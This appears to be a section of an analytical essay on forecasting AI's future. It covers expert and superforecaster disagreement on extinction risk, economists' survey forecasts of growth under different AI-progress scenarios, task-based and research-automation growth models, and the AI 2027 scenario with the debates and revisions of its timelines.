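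A single expert's forecast shows only that person's uncertainty. The typical LEAP expert's middle 50% range for work hours in 2030 ran from 9% to 28%, while the combined forecast's ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Murphy and colleagues caution that such a combination isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, because averaging the curves of well-calibrated people can produce a badly calibrated one.

### Months of argument about extinction

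If experts disagree because they know different things, their forecasts should converge when they share information. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, debated them in teams and revised them. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share what they knew.

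IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a tournament figure of nearly 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, in a machine-written summary, attributes a median of 3% to experts, about eight times the 0.38% it attributes to superforecasters. It also reports that the two groups' forecasts converged very little.

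Argument might not close such a gap. Moving a superforecaster from 0.38% to 3% requires evidence that is about eight times as likely if the experts are right about the danger as if she is. An experiment can provide that, but a clever argument rarely does, because people can also make clever arguments for false conclusions. A careful forecaster therefore discounts the arguments she hears, and the experts can discount her arguments for a lower number for the same reason.

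Nothing that happened during the four months could settle the matter either. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and someone who puts it at 0.38% can make the same predictions about next year's models, chip sales and benchmark scores, so the results need not change either person's mind. The incentives may have made forecasters even less likely to change their minds. If the organisers pay a forecaster for accurately predicting her own group's judgment, and she expects that judgment to stay the same, she has a financial reason to keep her forecast the same too.

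More recent forecasts show the same pattern on narrower questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters may also give the same estimate for different reasons. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists attributed the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue dramatically without any more staff. People who agree on a number for such different reasons will probably revise it differently when news arrives.

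### Whether to give numbers at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a normal technology, argue that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from craters and orbits, but forecasters have no such record or agreed theory for AI catastrophe, so they have only their judgment. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting AI catastrophe.

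The arithmetic of rare events supports them. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100 and the experts gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. A hundred independent risks of the same size would be much more informative. If each had a 3% chance of happening, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened, compared with 68% if each had a 0.38% chance. But nobody can run a hundred such trials, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to record the result.

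Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others considered it low and the evidence very weak, and another group declined to give a number because they thought too little is known for any estimate.

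Narayanan objects to probabilities that nobody can test, especially when governments might use them to justify drastic measures. He has no objection to forecasting in general, and he co-authored LEAP's main paper. Most of LEAP's questions concern things that people will be able to count, such as driverless taxi rides in 2030.

Such numbers can enter policy directly. IDM describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A regulator who applied the 10% rule without noticing this would treat a risk of large financial losses the same as a risk of mass deaths.

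The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments cannot avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Imagine a safety measure that would cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the measure is worth its cost when

*p* × 0.1 × $10 trillion > $10 billion

which means when *p*, the chance of catastrophe without the measure, exceeds 1%. A government that weighs only costs and benefits and rejects the measure is acting as if the chance were below 1%, whether or not any minister has thought about it. Leaving the number out makes that assumption harder to criticise.

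The reply is sound, but it proves less than people sometimes claim. The government's decision implies only that the chance is on one side of 1%, not that it is a particular figure such as 0.38%. Ministers may also have reasons that have little to do with the odds of catastrophe, such as reducing fraud. If nobody knows the chance to within a factor of a hundred, calculating with a precise figure makes a guess look like a measurement.

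Stating a range is a sensible compromise, because a range is often enough to settle the decision. Suppose the chance lies between the tournament's 0.38% and 3%. If the measure cost $1 billion, it would be worth it at any chance above 0.1%, so both groups should support it. If it cost $50 billion, the chance would have to be above 5%, so both should reject it. Only the $10 billion version, which needs a chance above 1%, depends on who is right, so better evidence would be worth paying for in that case.

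A forecaster who gives a range should also explain what it covers. The 0.38% and 3% are the medians of two groups, and many people in each group gave figures outside that range. The Nordic mathematicians' 60–80% is far above it and would justify even the $50 billion version.

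## Forecasts that depend on how far AI gets, and economic models

An economist may predict that AI will add little to growth because she doubts that AI will improve much, or because she expects it to improve enormously but doubts that the economy will respond. Researchers can separate these two beliefs with conditional forecasts, by asking how likely each level of AI progress is and how fast the economy would grow at each level.

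Three invented forecasters all expect the US economy to grow by 2% a year unless AI progresses rapidly.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth with rapid progress | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Emil | 60% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Farah | 20% | 8% | 3.2% |

Farah's unconditional forecast, for example, is (0.2 × 8%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 3.2%.

Emil thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Dana does, but their growth forecasts differ by only 0.4 points. Farah agrees with Dana about how likely rapid progress is, yet forecasts one point more growth than she does. News about AI models could settle Dana's disagreement with Emil, but not the one with Farah, which is about the effects of rapid progress. If rapid progress never comes, nobody will find out whether Dana or Farah was right.

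### Five groups and three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put questions of this kind to five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 staff at AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers, plus 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They usually combine the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts".

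A summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calls its economists "leading". That is generous, since only two came from the list of well-known economists and 42% had fewer than 1,000 citations. They were also younger and more often European than the economists invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents.

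Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | Makes rapid advances in solar cells in automated labs | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | Does half of those that take a person a day | Does almost all that take five days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
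| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Work in any home or factory in the world |

These levels describe what AI can do, and respondents could assume that regulation or habit would delay adoption. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

Respondents estimated the probability that each scenario would be the one a panel of experts most often chose as the best match for 2030. This question is clearer than the one in LEAP's 2025 survey, which asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario. On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14%.

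Their median forecasts for annual growth between 2025 and 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.6) + (0.14 × 3.3) = 2.47

which matches the economists' unconditional median of 2.5%. Growth over the previous five years was 2.4%. So economists expected AI to get much better and the economy to carry on much as before. Even so, their forecast was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with.

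The groups differ more about the late 2040s, especially if AI has progressed rapidly by 2030:

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth, unconditional | Growth after rapid progress | Labour force participation in 2050 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
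| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The probabilities are means and the other figures are medians. The median forecast of the economists and AI experts combined is 4% growth after rapid progress. Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, excluding those in the armed forces or institutions. It was about 62% when the survey ended.

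### What the public forecast

The public thought rapid AI progress was slightly more likely than the economists did, and expected growth to be 1.7 percentage points higher if it happened, compared with the economists' 1.0. LEAP's survey about health found the opposite pattern, so the public may expect less than experts do in medicine but more in economics.

The public's growth figures are shaky, though. The growth comparison includes only 261 of the 401 people who finished the survey, and most of the others were left out because they gave contradictory answers. Typically, a person's unconditional forecast fell outside the range of their own three conditional ones, as if they had predicted 2% growth if it rains, 3% if it doesn't, and 4% overall. The researchers asked experts to reconsider such answers but did not contact the public. The public's median forecast for growth after rapid progress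 was even higher before the contradictory answers were removed, at 5%, so removing them does not explain the public's apparent optimism.

The survey also helps to interpret polls in which most Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs but don't say how many fewer. The median member of the public expected labor force participation to be 62% in 2030 and 60% in 2050. The forecast for 2050 was only about two points lower if AI progress is rapid. The polls had different respondents, and participation includes people who are looking for work and can't find it. But the figures suggest that many people who expect AI to destroy jobs have a fairly small loss in mind.

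Economists and the public disagreed much more about policy. A federal job guarantee had the support of 57.1% of the public and 13.7% of economists. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month had the support of 47.9% of the public and 37.4% of economists. Economists preferred retraining, which 71.8% of them supported. The two groups' unconditional forecasts were similar, so support for a basic income is a poor guide to how much change someone expects.

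### A richer and more unequal country

Economists expected rapid progress to change more than growth.

| Economists' median forecasts | Latest figure | 2050, unconditional | 2050, after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
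| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 40% | 62% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

The latest figures date from between 2023 and January 2025. An extra percentage point of annual growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in the unconditional forecast ($54.7 trillion against $43.7 trillion). Economists expected only 6% unemployment after rapid AI progress. This is compatible with a large fall in labor force participation, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

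Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks, the changes that the typical economist expects each have a precedent in American history. Labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs. The richest tenth last owned 80% of the country's wealth in 1939, and economic growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973.

Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. Economists expected labor force participation to fall by 7 percentage points, from 62% to 55%, by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and by 2.8 points if it is slow. The difference of 4.2 points, applied to about 270 million people, comes to 11 million, which the researchers round down. This calculation treats the slow scenario as a world without AI.

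That assumption is doubtful for two reasons. First, the scenarios describe AI in 2030, and AI could start slowly and still become extremely capable by 2045. If economists expected it to catch up, the comparison understates AI's effect. Second, a conditional forecast doesn't isolate a cause. If a trade war cut off the supply of chips, for example, AI would progress slowly and the economy would suffer, but only partly because of the slow progress. The researchers acknowledge that worlds with fast and slow AI progress would differ in other ways too.

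Weighting also affects these results. When the researchers adjusted for experience and location, the economists' medians for the rapid scenario fell from 4% to 3.5% for growth and from 58% to 55% for participation. The adjustment made some economists' answers count nearly 13 times as much as others'. The changes in the medians are small compared with the economists' own uncertainty, but with only 69 economists, a half-point difference in growth means little.

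### What experts disagree about

In a 2025 essay that Karger and colleagues quote, Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, an economist who expects little growth and an engineer who expects explosive growth would make similar forecasts if they agreed on what AI could do.

To test this, the researchers divided up the variance in the forecasts. As in the LEAP study, they separated each person's own doubt from disagreement between people. They then split both according to whether the variation arose within a scenario or from not knowing which scenario would happen. For the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the result was:

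| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's doubt about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Cunningham's claim concerns the two rows on disagreement. Disagreement about growth within a scenario is about 50 times as large as disagreement about the odds. For participation in 2050, the figures are 39.7% for disagreement within a scenario and 0.2% for disagreement about the odds.

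Some of that participation gap reflects a split between forecasters who expected high growth and those who didn't. About a quarter of economists expected growth of at least 5% a year to 2030 under rapid progress. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the rest. Superforecasters were even more divided, at 30% and 59%, though only ten were in the high-growth group. People who expect AI to produce a lot of growth seem to expect it to do so by replacing workers.

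Disagreement about the odds of each scenario has little effect on these forecasts because economists expect growth to differ little between scenarios. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one point to growth, that 13-point gap changes the forecast by only 0.13 points. If it brought 30% growth, a figure some writers on AI have discussed, the same gap would change the forecast by nearly four points. In a hypothetical example from Karger and colleagues, disagreement about the odds matters more than disagreement about growth within scenarios. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while another gives it 10% and expects 6%. Disagreement about the odds then accounts for 11% of the variance, compared with 3% for disagreement about growth within scenarios.

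The calculation also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so if one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, their disagreement is treated as one about growth within a scenario. Judging roughly from the spread of the economists' probabilities, counting this as disagreement about AI would reduce the ratio from about 50 to 1 to about 7 to 1. For 2050, the calculation also counts any disagreement about how far AI will get after 2030 as disagreement about economics. The researchers point out that two people may imagine different capabilities when they read the same description.

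About two-thirds of the 16.1% comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists may simply disagree about immigration, trade or an ageing population. Karger and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute the disagreement to "the economic effects of highly capable AI systems". But the rapid scenario alone contributes 5.6%, far more than disagreement about the odds, so their conclusion probably holds for these economists. Cunningham could still be right about the wider public argument, because the survey included hardly anyone who expected growth of 30%.

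LEAP ran a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and the results support the same conclusion. LEAP's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the 10% that the median economist gave in the main study, but both groups' median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5%.

### Whether economists rely too much on the past

Critics can object that economists are applying growth rates from a world without such machines to a world that has them. Some of the economists' written reasons are open to this objection. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a number of them doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. A forecaster using the same reasoning in 1750 would have ruled out the growth of the next two centuries.

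The survey may have encouraged respondents to rely on past growth, because it showed them a graph of it as they answered. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have stayed too close to the graph. Hiding it from a random half of them would show how much it affected their forecasts. Superforecasters relied on past growth the most, according to their written reasons, yet their growth forecasts for rapid AI progress were slightly higher than the economists'. Reliance on past growth therefore can't be the only reason the economists' forecasts were low.

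The economists' most common reason was slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor also expect. The economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned that power stations and data centres take years to build.

These delays are a good reason to expect little effect on growth by 2030 but a weaker reason to expect little by 2050, when firms would have had 20 years to adopt AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Economists expected that, after rapid progress, AI would assist with 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, yet their forecast for annual growth rose only from 3.3% to 3.5%.

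This is less inconsistent than it looks, because growth depends on how quickly the use of AI is spreading or improving. If AI takes on another 2% of work each year, it can add about the same amount to growth each year, whether it already does 10% of the work or 60%. Fewer people would also be working. In the rapid scenario, economists expected output per hour to grow by 4% a year in the late 2040s. With total output growing by 3.5%, hours worked would have to shrink by about half a per cent a year. (These are medians of separate questions, and the productivity figure covers only part of the economy, so the sum is approximate.)

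The objection is therefore stronger against the forecasts for rapid progress than against the unconditional ones. The unconditional forecasts give slow or moderate progress an 86% chance, so past growth is a reasonable starting point for them. In the rapid scenario, AI can do scientific research and robots can work in any factory. Electricity and cars could do neither, so their history is a much weaker guide. Respondents who forecast the most growth tended to emphasise scientific breakthroughs. Some also doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure, or that the United States would still exist.

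### Models that count tasks

An economic model requires its author to write down how better AI would lead to more output, which a survey respondent can leave vague. In the simplest models, the author counts the tasks AI could take over and multiplies by the savings:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's costs in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Suppose, for illustration, that over the next decade firms profitably use AI for tasks that make up 5% of all costs, and that it cuts the cost of each task by 15%. Productivity would rise by 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% over the decade, or about 0.075 percentage points a year.

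The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a similar total in 2024. According to Karger and colleagues, who review this literature, he estimated that AI would add about 0.07 points a year to productivity growth in the near term. He argued that most of the tasks AI could affect were of low value, could not yet be automated reliably, or both.

The formula can also give a larger answer. If firms used AI for tasks that make up 20% of costs and saved 30% on them, the gain would be 6% over the decade, or about 0.6 points a year. Aghion and Bunel, also writing in 2024, estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. These estimates were based on what GPT-4 could do with additional software, so they are little help in predicting the effects of an AI that can run a laboratory.

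Filippucci and colleagues got a lower range, 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Their model accounts for Baumol's cost disease. When some industries become far more productive, their products get cheaper, and people spend a growing share of their money on things that have not improved, such as childcare. Further progress in the improved industries then adds less and less to overall growth.

As an extreme case of this limit, suppose half of all costs are for tasks AI cannot do, and every product needs those tasks and the ones AI can do in fixed proportions. Even if AI did its half for nothing, output could at most double, because everyone could move to the remaining tasks. If that took ten years, growth would be about 7% a year over the decade, but it would not stay higher afterwards.

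After 25 years, an extra 0.07 percentage points of annual growth makes an economy about 2% larger than it would otherwise be, while an extra 1.3 points makes it 38% larger. All of these estimates are far below the growth that the strongest believers in transformative AI expect.

### Models in which AI does the research

Much higher forecasts usually depend on AI producing new ideas as well as existing goods. In ordinary growth models, people do the research, so the number of researchers can't grow much faster than the population for long. If AI can do research, a richer economy can build more computers and run more AI researchers. They find better technology, which makes the economy richer again.

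Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of an economy's technology takes 20 years, and each doubling allows it to run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling also requires more research than the last:

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 20 years | 15 years | 11 years |
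| 2 times as much | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 3 times as much | 20 years | 30 years | 45 years |

In the first row, the second doubling takes 1.5 times as much work but has twice as many researchers, so it takes 0.75 × 20 = 15 years. Each doubling is a quarter shorter than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take only 80 years in total. Real economies would run out of energy or materials long before that, so the useful prediction is that growth accelerates until something else limits it. In the third row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

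People who agree that AI will automate research can still disagree widely about growth. Karger and colleagues review work that reaches different conclusions. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which growth keeps accelerating if AI automates both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds that growth will far exceed recent rates by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Korinek has modelled an economy that grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

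*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, lets users see how these assumptions interact. It combines models of how computing power leads to more capable AI and how AI automates work with a growth model in which research drives technology. Investment responds to conditions in the economy, and rapid changes carry extra costs. Users choose the assumptions, including policies, and an interactive website simulates the results. This makes *GATE* more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting what will happen.

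The ranges from economic models also tend to understate uncertainty, because they cover only the uncertainties the author included. Aghion and Bunel's lowest estimate, 0.5 percentage points a year, is about seven times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07. They varied how quickly firms adopt AI and how many tasks are worth automating, but both estimates are for AI much like that of 2024. Neither estimate, nor an average of the two, accounts for the possibility that AI will automate research, which could matter more than anything they varied.

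Survey respondents can take war, social collapse and loss of control over AI into account even if nobody has modelled them, and some economists mentioned these possibilities when they explained their growth forecasts. Under rapid AI progress, the median economist forecast annual growth of 1% to 7% in the late 2040s, with a 10% chance of lower growth and a 10% chance of higher growth. But the economists did not have to show how they got from a possible war to a growth rate, so others cannot check that step as they could check an equation.

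## Scenarios and plans that do not need agreed probabilities

A scenario is a consistent story of what could happen, whereas a forecast is a claim about how likely something is. A forecaster who worries that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips might take half a point off her growth forecast. She could also write a scenario that describes who blockades whom, how long the chips last, and what the AI companies do next. People can examine a scenario step by step without agreeing on its odds, and a government can check one plan against several scenarios. Writers often combine scenarios with forecasts, and the best-known scenario about AI is also a forecast.

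### How a small team wrote AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to build better ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-writers published it in April 2025. In the story, Chinese spies steal a model in February 2027, AI takes over coding at OpenBrain in March, and during the year AI overtakes every human at every task. Readers can choose between two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown". Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-writer, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that the team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

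AI 2027 was written one period at a time, from the period up to mid-2025 through to the ending. The team then discarded that draft and started again. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 they assumed that AI would be speeding up AI research and raised their estimates accordingly, though they admit that this later period is much less predictable. More than 100 people gave feedback.

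The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play executives or officials and decide how to respond as events unfold. These can reveal reactions that a writer working alone would miss, but they are weak evidence of what real governments would do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 rounds of another AI game, played over four years. Races between developers were repeatedly destabilising, and international cooperation was repeatedly crucial. Every group played the same game, so its rules may have produced some of these results.

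Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that he was trying to guess what would happen, whereas most fiction aims to entertain or prove a point. His co-writer Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends reading the text both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to persuade readers of its writers' millenarian beliefs.

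### AI that speeds up AI research

The plot depends on what the team calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, researchers who use AI improve their algorithms as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without it.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's system | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |

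The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, which the team estimates is about half of current progress. The rest comes from more computing power, so a multiplier of 1.5 would make overall progress about a quarter faster (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25).

AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is just one part of research and each additional coder helps less.

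The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long it would take to get from superhuman coders to systems far beyond human ability, assuming superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. The pace of events in the accompanying story's 2027 was roughly the team's median guess, but they thought events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower. A year of the story's events could then take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

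### Why the team chose 2027

Several newspapers took the title to mean that the team was confident AI would surpass humans in 2027. In fact 2027 was their mode, the year they thought likelier than any other single year. Their medians were later. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. (The team counts a system as AGI if it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard of performance than LEAP's.)

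The most likely date for a milestone (the mode) usually comes before the median date when the milestone could arrive decades late but only a few years early. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Lifland's August 2026 forecast for when AI will fully automate coding. He saw a 10% chance by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. His 10% date is about two and a half years before his median, and his 90% date is more than 40 years after it.

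In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would move more slowly about four times in five. Including that description in the title would have prevented some confusion. When the team's dates later moved back, The Guardian and other newspapers compared the team's old most likely date with newer estimates of a different kind, which made the change look larger than it was.

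### The argument over the timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI would match the best coders, assuming no nuclear war, pandemic, deliberate slowdown or serious disruption to supply chains. It relies heavily on METR's time horizons. The blogger titotal examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Lifland released an improved version while titotal was writing, but titotal maintained that most of his objections still stood.

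According to a response called *The practical value of flawed models*, much of the critique concerns the model's "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If, for example, the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take only 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. On such a curve, AI's starting ability hardly matters. The table shows how long two systems would need to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

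| Starting time horizon | Doubling every four months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| One second | 91 months | 36 months |

The weaker system starts with a time horizon 3,600 times shorter, but on the accelerating curve it arrives only nine months later. A forecast like this depends much more on the shape of the curve the forecaster chose than on METR's measurements.

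One argument for some acceleration is that a system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. But this argument doesn't show when the acceleration would start or how strong it would be.

The team replied that it should have been clearer about how important this assumption was. It called the model the least bad one available and thought it was worth publishing because people could see where the dates came from and people like titotal could find the faults. Some critics answered that a bad model can be worse than none, and cited the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. The team seems right to have published the model, but letting people inspect a model doesn't mean its date is well supported. By July 2025, updates to the forecast had moved the median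 date for superhuman coders a year and a half later.

In August 2026, Lifland and his colleagues went further and wrote that using time horizons in this way has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon a system needs to replace human coders, and experts disagree strongly about the acceleration. Lifland's group prefers to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In its simplest form, the method subtracts 1 from the uplift to get the part that AI adds, and assumes that this part keeps doubling at a steady rate.

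Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 once AI has fully automated coding. The part that AI adds must then grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so on these estimates AI fully automates coding in May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the current uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, and starting from that figure would bring the date forward to the autumn of 2027. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the smallest possible figure, which would push the date back to the spring of 2030. METR thinks its own result is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Still, people can at least measure uplift in an office, unlike the shape of a future curve.

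### Later, then earlier again

AI Futures Project rebuilt its model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. During 2026 the dates moved earlier again.

| Forecast as of | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
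| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Full coding automation | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Full coding automation | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the spring revision. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from five and a half months to four. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the time horizon he thought necessary for full coding automation from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that second change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

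The largest revision followed METR's November report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

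All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues got their new dates by keeping only the simulated runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure. In the median remaining run, the superhuman researcher arrived in February 2027. They got later dates when they also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2, and simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Filtering runs against evidence is reasonable, but fewer than one run in 25 produced so large a speed-up, so the filter kept the wrong runs if METR's estimate is too high.

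Anthropic's redactions make METR's estimate hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is alarmed by the results, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Other indicators are slower. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%, whereas the new estimate of AI's own contribution is five months ahead of it. Naam points out that between June and October, the length of real tasks that agents inside OpenAI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the AI 2027 curve implied. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027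 a little below 50%. He adds that people who changed their minds because of METR should mostly have done so months earlier.

The team still assumes in its forecasts that nobody will deliberately slow AI down by much. The team would be delighted if the AI companies acted on their leaders' calls for a slowdown, and the 2027 date would then no longer apply.

### Detail makes a story vivid and less likely

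Suppose a story requires five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

If a story has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the odds are about two to one against the whole story, even though every step is likely. With ten such steps, the chance falls to 11%. Readers can easily forget this conjunction problem when the story is vivid.

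The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, calls the AI 2027 scenario unrealistically smooth in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. Tariffs, terrorist attacks, wars and criminal chief executives can all disrupt AI development, and bad luck can slow it down more than good luck can speed it up.

Suppose a project has five stages, each with an 80% chance of taking four months and a 20% chance of taking 16. The chance that every stage takes its most likely time, for a total of 20 months, is only 33%. There is a 41% chance that exactly one stage runs late, and the project's median and mean durations are both 32 months. A writer who always picks the most likely next event will therefore tend to finish the story too early, even if each choice is sensible.

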